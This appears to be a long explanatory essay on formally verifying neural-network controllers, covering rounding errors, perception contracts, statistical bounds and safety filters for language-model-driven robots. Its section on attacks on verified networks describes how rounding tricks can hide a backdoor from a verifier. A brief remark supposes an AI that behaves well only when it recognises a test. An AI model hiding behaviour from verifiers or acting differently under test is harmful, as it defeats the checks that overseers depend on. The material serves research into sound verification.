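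Suppose a robot can only drive forwards and has stopped 1 centimetre from a wall. Each round lasts one second, and Angel can change any speed by up to 0.1 centimetres per second. Demon can't choose a speed below zero, so Angel can keep the robot moving forwards at 0.1 centimetres per second until it hits the wall in the eleventh round. Stopping further away only delays the collision. Teuber and colleagues solve the problem by letting the robot reverse. At the wall, Demon chooses −0.1, so the actual speed is between −0.2 and 0. This works for any δ up to half the robot's maximum speed, because the actual reverse speed can reach 2δ and can't exceed that maximum.

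The cruise-control envelope from the 2024 VerSAILLE study had a similar weakness. Its invariant only requires a gap large enough for the car to match the speed of the car in front by braking at the maximum rate B, so a car at the edge of the invariant has to brake at exactly B. Suppose B is 100 and the gap is closing at 100. The car then needs a gap of 100²/200 = 50. If a small error reduces the braking to 99, it needs about 50.5, so a car with a gap of 50 hits the car in front. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope so it no longer relied on perfect braking, then proved in KeYmaera X that the new version was safe and robust.

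Robustness guarantees only that a good action exists in each state. The network also has to choose one. Its specification therefore becomes:

*In every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's output passes the monitor after any permitted error.*

This is still a statement about real numbers, with the errors as extra variables, so N³V, the verifier from the 2024 study, can check it. If the check succeeds, any implementation whose total error stays within the bound is safe.

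### Turning an error bound into code

The error bound determines how precise the code has to be. Teuber and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. With eight bits after the point, for example, numbers go up in steps of 1/256, and cutting off the remaining digits causes an error of at most 1/256. The tool Daisy calculates how such errors could build up through the network. It adds bits until the worst-case error is within the bound, then tries to remove bits from individual variables. Another tool turns the result into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture.

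For example, a 32-bit version of a simple formula for controlling the robot had a worst-case rounding error of about 0.000005 and took 68 clock cycles. The safety proof allowed an error of 0.25, so Daisy could produce a version that used at most 17 bits and took 30 cycles.

The networks left less room for savings. The continuous cruise-control network can output any acceleration within a range, while the discrete one outputs full braking, no acceleration or full acceleration. The other two are the collision-avoidance networks that N³V had already proved safe in exact arithmetic.

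| Network | Error bound | Time to verify without errors | Time to verify with errors | Time to generate code | Bits at uniform precision | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous cruise control | 1.0 | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours | 32 | 567 |
| Discrete cruise control | 0.01 | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2.0 hours | 32 | 579 |
| "Do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 42 | 655 |
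| "Do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours | 42 | 656 |

The bound of 25⁻³ for the collision-avoidance networks, about 0.00006, is an odd choice and may be a misprint. The extra verification time is modest, and engineers need to generate the code only once per network. Reducing the precision of individual variables saved 2 to 6 per cent of the bits and hardly affected the running time. At 100 megahertz, an ordinary speed for such a chip, even 656 cycles take less than 7 microseconds.

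A network that chooses from a list of actions scores each one and picks the highest, so when two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny error can change its choice from full acceleration to full braking. Greater precision can't prevent this entirely, so the verifier has to show that wherever an error could change the decision, every action the network might choose is safe.

A single bound has to cover every error in the action, including errors from rounding and from worn brakes. If Daisy saves bits by letting rounding error fill the whole bound, there is no room for error from the brakes. Unlike VeriPhy's chain, this one ends with Daisy and the tool that produces the circuit, neither of which has a machine-checked proof of its own.

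### Attacks on verified networks

N³V relies on another verifier, nnenum, which calculates in floating point. Zombori and colleagues observed in 2021 that nnenum's developers had knowingly accepted unreliable arithmetic for speed. N³V double-checks any counterexample nnenum finds, but if nnenum finds none, N³V accepts that result unchecked. Rounding can therefore cause an error in the verifier as well as in the network.

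Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such errors systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory always finds either a proof or a counterexample. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs and did not alter the weights afterwards. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification and adjusted the pixels at random by less than a millionth, until rounding errors made the running network misclassify the image, although MIPVerify had "proved" that no permitted change could do so.

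Each of the five ways of running the network on ordinary processors and graphics chips required a separate search. Each way adds up the same numbers differently and so makes different rounding errors. A proof about "the network" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the software and hardware that will run it.

An attacker who can design the network can use rounding errors to hide its behavior from a verifier. Zombori and colleagues built a network in which one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If MIPVerify's solver adds the 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. The neuron is then a switch that is on in the running network but off in the verifier's calculation. MIPVerify missed the switch with every setting and all three solvers they tried.

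They used the switch to hide a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is slightly bright, the network does whatever the attacker wants, yet it passes verification exactly as the original did. The huge weights would make a reviewer suspicious, so they also replaced them with normal-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. Slightly changing all the weights at random defeats this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

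Even a formally verified checker can give false assurances about a running network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one that avoids rounding errors in its own calculations by using exact fractions. The checker uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly a network's scores can change. If the winning class leads another by more than L × r, no input change of size r or less can let the other overtake it. But this reasoning fails for a network that rounds, because rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount however small the input change is.

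For three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only when r was around a millionth or less. A search of the certified test images found none at normal values of r. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled it out in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network was still 98.3 per cent accurate. The checker certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search found that 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

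Murray solves this by requiring a larger lead, with an allowance for the worst possible rounding error. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the known false certificates. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, with much help from AI tools, but the program that runs the check is unverified Python.

These results suggest that rounding alone is unlikely to make an honestly trained controller dangerous. An error of a millionth hardly matters when a robot's sensor is off by 3 centimetres. Rounding matters more when a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to rule out hidden behaviour.

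The best-known verifiers don't yet guarantee bounds on a deployed network's output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes these from bounds on the network's exact output, because a deployed network may add numbers in an unpredictable order. Every verifier tested in the paper failed to bound the deployed output. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) describes backdoors triggered only by a particular number format or order of addition, so a network can behave well on the verifier's computer but misbehave in a car whose computer uses a different format or order.

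Fixed-point arithmetic removes part of the problem, because integers add up to the same total in any order unless they overflow. Jia and Rinard also recommend networks that use only fixed-point arithmetic. Verifying these networks at the level of bits is harder in theory than verifying ReLU networks over the real numbers, which is one reason to verify the real-number network and bound the rounding error separately.

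### Certificates that a prover can check

A more general remedy for errors inside a verifier is to have it write out a proof, or certificate, that a small and trustworthy program can check. A counterexample is already a certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. To show that no counterexample exists, the verifier has to record the steps of its proof.

For a ReLU network, the record can be a list of cases with a short calculation for each. The corridor robot's proof could serve as such a certificate. It shows that the two-neuron network never outputs a speed above 25 by handling separately the cases where the second neuron is on and off. For a larger network, the certificate also lists the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. The checker does the arithmetic with exact fractions and confirms that the list covers every case. This works however the verifier found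 the proof, but a certificate for a network with hundreds of neurons may contain an enormous number of cases.

Some verifiers can already produce such proofs. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Imandra has a formally verified checker that can import them from Marabou. But their Vehicle language, which connects network verifiers to theorem provers, didn't yet use these proofs in 2026. When Marabou reports that a network meets its specification, Vehicle passes this result to Rocq or Imandra as an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. In the prover, the network is a function with unknown contents, so the prover has no way to check the claim.

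Vehicle's Isabelle version makes the dependence easier to see by stating the network's specification as an explicit assumption. Every theorem about the machine then holds for any controller that satisfies this assumption. If Marabou is wrong, those theorems are still true, but they don't apply to the network in the machine. Daggitt and colleagues expect that engineers will eventually be able to replace the unspecified controller with the actual network, and the assumption with an imported proof that Isabelle would check.

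Even then, the certificate would describe the network in exact arithmetic. To apply it to a running controller, engineers would need a bound on the rounding errors and a compiler they could trust.

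## Cameras, language models and other components that resist specification

Even a perfect verifier can prove only what someone has specified. One inequality was enough to specify the crosswind car's network, but nobody knows how to write a specification for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

A solver cannot check the obvious specification for a pedestrian-detection network, "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network outputs 'pedestrian'", because no one can state "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. Clothes, posture, light and distance all change the pixels, and the same dark patch may be a sleeve in one image and wet asphalt in another. If someone found such a condition, it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

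Engineers have examples instead of a specification. People label images, and each label gives the right answer for one image. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ different values. Nearly all of these are noise, but a car's camera could still capture far too many different images for people to label.

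The image classifiers in the verification competition did have a specification, which was that small changes to the pixels of a known image must not change the answer. This covers only images very similar to the known ones, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian whom nobody has photographed. Even if a photographed pedestrian moves half a step to the left, pixels all along the outline change from coat-coloured to road-coloured, which is a much larger change than the proof permits. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object to pixel-based limits for a similar reason and instead bound how the image changes as the camera or the scene moves. That requires a usable formula for the image, which is easier to find for a simple scene than for a crowded street. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a network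 that answers "empty road" to every image is perfectly robust.

Hsieh addresses this problem by treating the camera and the network as one component that estimates a position. That component can have a clear specification, such as "the reported distance to the lane's centre is within 10 centimetres of the true distance". But whether it meets the specification depends not only on the network but also on lenses, weather and road paint, and there are no equations for those to give a solver.

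### A verified monitor with a wrong distance

Suppose the corridor robot uses a camera and a neural network to measure its distance from the obstacle. The robot is 5 centimetres away, but the network outputs 50. The controller proposes full speed, 25 centimetres per second. Because 50 is above the monitor's threshold of 5.5, the monitor passes the proposal to the motors. The robot hits the obstacle 0.2 seconds later.

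The monitor's code worked as proved, but the theorem assumes sound sensing, which the camera didn't provide. The plant monitor may also fail to detect the sensing error. The proof therefore has to include a statement about the camera, and engineers have to work out what kind of statement they can justify.

### Working back from the safety proof

One answer is to calculate from the theorem how wrong the camera's readings can be. The corridor robot's proof requires only that the true distance be at least 5.5 centimetres whenever the network reports at least 5.5. This is much weaker than requiring accurate readings everywhere. At 70 centimetres from the obstacle, the network can report 30 or 300 without harm, and a reading that is too low causes at worst an unnecessary stop. *Refining Perception Contracts*, a 2023 study of vision-based landing, describes related work that derives the weakest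 sufficient assumption about a learned component from the requirements on the whole system.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted readings. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state within the invariant, and in every environment the contract covers, the real reading is in M(x).
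- **Correctness:** if the machine is within the invariant and the controller receives any reading in M(x), the next state is also within the invariant.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller, the plant and the set M, but conformance involves the real camera and can only be tested.

Miao and colleagues also wanted to use the contract while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. They invert it by collecting all the states that could have produced a given reading. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states within the invariant were the true one. For instance, if the network reports a gap of 40 metres in fog, and the true gap could be anywhere from 25 to 45, the car behaves as though it were 25. They prove that this keeps the car safe if conformance holds and if an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others.

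They tested the method on 54 simulated drives, one for each combination of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. One network located the car in front and another located the lane lines. All 54 drives were safe when the controllers used perfect readings from the simulator. When they used the networks' readings instead, the nine drives in clear weather were safe, but all 45 in rain or fog ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 drives safe and lengthened those 33 by only 2.8 per cent on average.

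The other 12 failed because conformance did not hold, meaning the true state was sometimes missing from the set. Miao and colleagues had learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, using a neural network that returns a spread of answers instead of one. On new data, the set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. The theorem is sound, but its assumption was false, which is usually why guarantees of this kind fail. Rescuing 33 of 45 drives is still a large practical gain. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar learned set to land a real quadcopter safely on a pad where a controller without it failed.

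### Approximate abstractions

Hsieh assumes that conformance will be imperfect and measures how imperfect it is. The camera and the network are replaced by an abstraction, a simple mathematical stand-in for a complicated component. In this case it is a formula that gives the possible readings at each true position. Hsieh requires the abstraction to be safe, meaning that a car whose readings always fit it provably stays within the invariant. Sampling then estimates how often the real readings fit.

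*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applies this to lane keeping in a simulated electric vehicle. It divides the possible positions and headings into regions and uses a heatmap to show where in the lane the network's readings fit the abstraction. Where the fit is poor, engineers can collect more training images or slow the car down.

The heatmap doesn't give the probability of an accident. If 99 per cent of readings fit, the other 1 per cent may be harmless errors or may all occur on the same bend. The percentage also applies only to the mix of lighting and road surfaces in the sample, so engineers have to measure it again when that mix changes.

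### Missing one frame in 10,000

Whether errors occur singly or together can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for an hour, the camera takes 10 frames a second, and the network misses the pedestrian in 1 frame in 10,000. We should expect 3.6 misses in the hour's 36,000 frames. A contract requiring the network never to miss would probably be broken within about twenty minutes.

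A better contract tolerates isolated misses. The monitor stores the nearest obstacle from the last three frames, and the contract requires only that at least one of any three consecutive frames shows the pedestrian. The monitor may now base a decision on information that is 0.2 seconds old, and its next decision comes 0.1 seconds later, so the time limit ε in the proof grows from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car in the earlier example then needs to be 87 metres from a stationary obstacle instead of 79. Storing obstacles for longer also makes the car react for longer to ones that aren't there.

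If each miss is independent of the others, those 8 metres buy a great deal. Three misses in a row have a probability of one in a trillion. But successive frames show the same person in the same dark coat under the same broken streetlight. Suppose that after one miss the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9, while the overall rate stays at 1 in 10,000:

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
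|---|---|---|
| Missed frames per hour | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1 frame | 10 frames |
| Runs of three or more per hour | 0.000000036 | 0.29 |
| Average time between such runs | 28 million hours | 3.4 hours |

Both columns have the same accuracy per frame. When misses are correlated, the average run of misses lasts a second, and the car covers 30 metres in that time. Extending the memory to ten frames wouldn't help much, since more than a third of the runs last at least that long.

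Correlation also makes the miss rate harder to measure. About 30,000 independent frames without a miss would justify 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Fifty minutes of video contains that many frames, but they may show just a few dozen pedestrians, so they are not independent.

### Probabilities from photographs of a taxiway

If errors are unavoidable, engineers can include their probabilities in the model and calculate the risk of an accident. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading angle and its distance from a taxiway's centre line.

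The analysis divides the possible positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counts the network's outputs on 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft was heading right in 1,972 of these, of which the network classified 1,017 correctly, 744 as "straight" and 211 as "left". In the model, the estimate for an aircraft heading right is therefore correct with probability 0.516, "straight" with probability 0.377 and "left" with probability 0.107. A "left" estimate is dangerous because, if the network also places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller steers it further right, past the permitted angle of 35 degrees.

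These probabilities replace the camera and the network, leaving a model small enough for a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the exact chance of reaching a bad state. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the table depends only on its outputs. Calculating the risk over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, but this treated the measured frequencies as exact. When Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed for sampling error, they could not calculate the risk beyond four steps within two hours.

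They also tried a runtime check that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. It rejected 18 per cent of the images, and accuracy on heading for the rest rose from 70 to 76 per cent. After a rejection the aircraft takes another picture, and it gives up after several rejections in a row. The aircraft rarely gives up in the model, because the model treats each picture as independent of the last, but on a real taxiway whatever spoiled the first picture will probably spoil the next.

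Păsăreanu and colleagues say openly that they assume a fixed distribution of images and independent, representative samples. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much depends on this. They separated the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's accuracy on heading was 91 per cent in the bright images and 54 per cent in the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line within 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9:

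| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row is effectively the original method. It doesn't describe any real journey, because conditions don't switch between day and night from one frame to the next. An operator who relied on 0.307 would underestimate the risk at night by almost half.

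Watson and colleagues also give a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. If the probability of an error in any one scenario is at most ε, and each scenario leaves the aircraft in a condition from which that limit still applies, the probability of an error over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 0.02, for example, the probability over ten scenarios is at most about 18 per cent. The rule covers any sequence of photographed conditions, but it doesn't cover snow if the data contain none.

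*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to detect when such a guarantee no longer holds. The researchers give each error probability a range instead of a single value, prove a minimum chance of success for the whole range, and then use data from the new environment to calculate how likely it is that the new probabilities still lie within the range. In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to come within 2 units of a target whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment it always succeeded, and the calculated confidence that the model still applied was between 65 and 78 per cent. When the researchers shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence fell to zero every time.

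That is the right behaviour, but the test was easy. Each shift was larger than the target's radius, and Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether these invalidated the model. A camera that gets slightly dirtier every week is probably closer to the cases they left out.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 test drives. If these drives and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference, the next drive's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

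The frames within one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. A common solution is to calculate a separate bound for every time step and add up the risks. For 95 per cent confidence over 50 steps, each step may then fail with a probability of only 0.001, which requires at least 999 recorded drives and usually gives a very loose bound. Bounding the largest error in the whole drive avoids both problems. It also handles correlated frames, since a run of bad frames counts as one bad drive.

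Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined such bounds with reachability analysis in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Their example is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner and a neural network to take a corner. The network makes most of its large errors near the corner, so a single bound for the whole track would be needlessly loose on the straight. They divided the track into regions, gave each its own bound, and split the total 5 per cent risk among the regions. They used 2,000 simulated runs to choose the regions and calculate the bounds, and another 2,000 for testing.

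With nine regions, the analysis showed with 95 per cent confidence that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls. In the test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5 per cent of the time. The reachability analysis took more than 200 hours for a 5-second drive (50 steps at 10 steps a second).

The reachable sets are proved, given the error bounds and the equations of motion, but the error bounds are statistical. They no longer apply on a different track or with a different scanner. They also don't apply with a different controller, because a car that drives differently gets different sensor readings. The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over runs, so it would still hold if one run in twenty took place in fog and the network failed in all of those. It is also modest compared with the earlier proofs, since twelve runs in a row, if independent, would have a combined guarantee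 of only 54 per cent for one minute.

### A second, simpler sensor

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the camera out of the safety check. A radar or laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest surface, whatever that surface is. A laboratory can test a specification such as "within 3 centimetres of the true distance, for surfaces that reflect at least this much light", which doesn't refer to pedestrians. If the monitor gets its distance readings from this sensor, then whatever mistakes the camera's network makes, the monitor's theorem still applies.

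The sensor's error and detection rate remain estimates, and they can be poor, as they were for the corridor robot's laser. The guarantee does not hold for glass, for a kerb below the beam, or in heavy rain. A rangefinder also can't detect a red light or tell a child from a drifting plastic bag, so the car will brake for the bag as well as the child. The rangefinder replaces the camera only for properties that concern distance.

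The monitor can also brake if either sensor reports an obstacle. If the camera misses 1 frame in 10,000 and the radar 1 in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both fail together about once in 280 hours. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in heavy rain, and the radar also fails in half of those cases, both fail together about every five and a half hours. Choosing sensors that fail for different physical reasons therefore matters more than choosing sensors that are each highly reliable.

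### Robots steered by language models

Some newer robots take instructions in ordinary language. A language model may write the plan, for example "open the drawer, pick up the cup, put it on the shelf", while conventional software controls the movements. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Neither model has a specification in the sense of ψ, since "do what the user meant, without hurting anyone" is even harder to define than "pedestrian".

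Researchers therefore write down some of the requirements and check those. They often use temporal logic, in which a formula can require that something always holds, eventually happens, or happens before something else. Signal temporal logic adds numbers and times, so it can express requirements such as "Always keep the gripper at least 5 centimetres from the vase". It also provides a numerical score for how well a movement satisfies the formula. If the distances during a movement are 12, 8 and 6 centimetres, the score is 1 centimetre, the margin between the smallest distance and the limit.

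Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use such requirements, and they differ in how much they can guarantee. *Logic-VLA* (2026) gives the model the formula as an extra input and trains it on movements that satisfy the formula. This may make violations rarer, but the model can still produce movements that violate the formula. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) has the model generate several short movements and picks the one that seems to make the most progress towards satisfying the formula. The logic is exact, but another learned model predicts what each movement will do, so a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong choice.

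A filter can give a stronger guarantee. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of explicit safety constraints to an existing model, on the grounds that training with penalties makes safety one goal among others rather than a hard limit. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) adjusts the probabilities of a pretrained model's actions during execution so that the robot satisfies a formula in signal temporal logic. Neither method requires retraining the model.

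*STeP* (2026) shows why such checks are useful. It derives formulas from the verbal instruction and uses them in planning and monitoring. Its tests record task completion and violations of added requirements separately, because a robot can put a cup on the shelf but pass through a forbidden area on the way. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, often broke the added requirements, as did a planner with the same high-level reasoning as STeP but no explicit formulas. The experiments included a real robot arm that sorted objects, handled fragile ones and shared its workspace.

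### What a filter's proof covers

A proof about the model would be a proof of ψ(N), which is infeasible for robot models of this size. The available proofs are about the filter. Like the proofs for the earlier guards, they hold for every source of proposed actions, so they give no reason to think the model works well. If the model proposes nonsense, the filtered robot is still safe in the stated sense but never completes a task.

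That generality covers only the proposed actions. In many designs, a learned model also supplies the filter with the locations of people and objects, and in a design like STeP's the formula itself comes from a verbal instruction. If a vision-language model mistakes a sleeping child for a pile of blankets, a correct filter with a correct formula about people will let the arm through. The theorem still holds after a change of model only if the filter's map and formula don't come from the model. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report its uncertainty and how long its answer remains valid, and return "unknown" when it can't determine an answer. A filter can then treat "unknown" as a failed check, as the corridor robot's monitor does, though this helps only when the component detects that it can't determine the answer.

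*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 review of robot manipulation, describes the guarantee as relative to the encoded constraint and the interface. Much physical harm lies outside both. For example, a kitchen robot may be required to keep its gripper at least 10 centimetres from any person. If it holds a 20-centimetre knife with its gripper 12 centimetres from someone's arm, it satisfies the constraint even though the knife could reach the arm. A formula about positions also does not cover a grip that is too tight, a pan that is too hot, or two cleaning products that become poisonous only when mixed. Nor does it cover later harm, such as when the robot leaves a glass at the edge of a table and a child knocks it off an hour after the last check.

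Engineers can add a constraint for each of these hazards once they have thought of it. The list may be nearly complete for a robot in a fenced factory cell, but it won't be for a robot in a home. Stopping the robot as a fallback has the same weakness, since a robot that freezes while pouring boiling water will keep pouring it.

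## What the proof assumes about the world, and the dispute over how far it reaches

Every proof depends on assumptions about the physical model, the specification, the operating domain, the hardware and the tools, which people have to justify by other means. For example, if the specification limits how close a kitchen robot's gripper can get to a person but omits the knife it holds, the robot can cut someone without violating the theorem. Each kind of assumption needs its own remedy, because a better braking model does not fix a faulty memory chip.

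### Five kinds of assumption

The physical model describes the plant and the people who interact with it. The ACAS X proof assumes that the pilot starts to follow each advisory within a few seconds, but many real pilots don't. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported 2025 figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for TCAS, the system ACAS X is meant to replace. About 65 per cent of pilots comply with an instruction to climb and 70 per cent with an instruction to descend, and fewer comply near the ground. If pilots treated ACAS X the same way, the theorem would not apply to about a third of its instructions. Compliance may improve because ACAS X raises fewer unnecessary alarms.

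A component can meet a specification that doesn't capture what people wanted. The standard properties for the ACAS Xu networks, for instance, don't cover how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found the combination unsafe. A network can satisfy every specified property and still steer an aircraft into a collision if none of those properties requires that the aircraft never collide.

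The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the machine to work. Below 1,000 feet, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend, because it might mistake an aircraft on the ground for a threat. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet. The airliner's crew received a general traffic alert 19 seconds before impact, but no instruction. US accident investigators found that TCAS had worked as intended. ACAS X for airliners has the same cut-off, so even a perfect proof about its instructions would not have covered this encounter.

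Hardware can fail in ways that the model of the computer leaves out. In many memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, even without permission to write there, an effect called Rowhammer. The seL4 kernel's isolation theorems assume that memory changes only when something writes to it, so an untrusted camera application could in principle alter the speed limiter's maximum even if the kernel has no bug. Equipment may also not be running. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), describes a 2006 collision over Brazil in which neither aircraft received a warning because one crew hadn't noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not operating.

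The tools are the programs that produce and check the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a wide search that found, among other things, that the IronFleet system's verification framework could accept incorrect programs if the operating system interrupted it with a signal or if someone had installed incompatible libraries.

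### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which must give consistent answers even when messages arrive late or servers crash. The servers follow rules, called protocols, that are easy to get wrong.

The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short, and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs.

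| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepted incorrect programs |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi's developers, for instance, had assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically come to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base.

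Three of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server had been offline and needed to catch up. If the server had missed about 200 requests, the packet containing them was too big for its buffer, and the server crashed. At about 2,500 requests, the packet was too big to send, and the leading server stopped answering clients. Once those two problems were fixed, a backlog of more than 500,000 requests made a function generated from verified code run out of stack memory. The function was logically correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it used. By contrast, the theorem about the corridor robot's sandbox explicitly assumes that there is enough memory.

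IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. The program did discard duplicate requests, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider the requirement part of their definition of correctness, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A drug pump verified against such a specification could give the same dose twice.

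Engineers can use this experiment as a general test by deliberately disabling parts of a program and checking whether the proof fails. If it doesn't, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues put this method and their other tests into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study left out bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core verifiers. The lack of protocol bugs is still impressive, because the researchers found many reports of such bugs in mature unverified systems. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should instead be compared with software checked by other methods for the same money. The objection is fair, and the study has no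 data to answer it. AI has since made proofs much cheaper, so the comparison might come out differently now than it would have in 2017.

Later cases follow a similar pattern. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection of Wi-Fi traffic by tricking devices into reinstalling an encryption key they had already used. Other researchers had proved the key exchange secure, but their model left out the moment when a device installs the key. In 2026, *finding bugs in raft implementations*, from Antithesis, a company that sells testing services, described faults in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Those programs had never been verified, so the faults don't count against proofs about code, but they show how much can go wrong when programmers translate a formally specified design by hand. Murray's false robustness certificates are closer to the problem of controllers,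 because the checker had been verified and the mismatch was between exact arithmetic and the running network.

In a robot, the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors is in the dangerous position. For the corridor robot, this code is the six functions its builders supply.

### The case for putting proofs at the centre

Some researchers still want proofs to be the main defence against dangerous AI. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. A small proof checker would also let people use a powerful AI's work without trusting the AI or the company that trained it, as in ARIA's gatekeeper plan.

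Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to much of the world's infrastructure. Chips would run only programs that carry proofs, and drones and DNA synthesisers would operate only within proved limits. They reason that an intelligent attacker will look for the rare inputs that testers missed, so a low failure rate in tests gives little assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof that covers every input leaves no exceptions for an attacker or a deceptive system to exploit, as long as its assumptions hold.

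In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes how this might work for a learned component. His group trained a small network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract the learned algorithm as a Python program, and then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof applies to the extracted program, which can then replace the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has extracted a readable program from a network that recognises pedestrians.

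Tegmark also proposes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as people, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The analogy supports requiring numbers better than it supports requiring proofs, because drug companies get their numbers from clinical trials rather than by proving from the laws of chemistry that a drug is safe.

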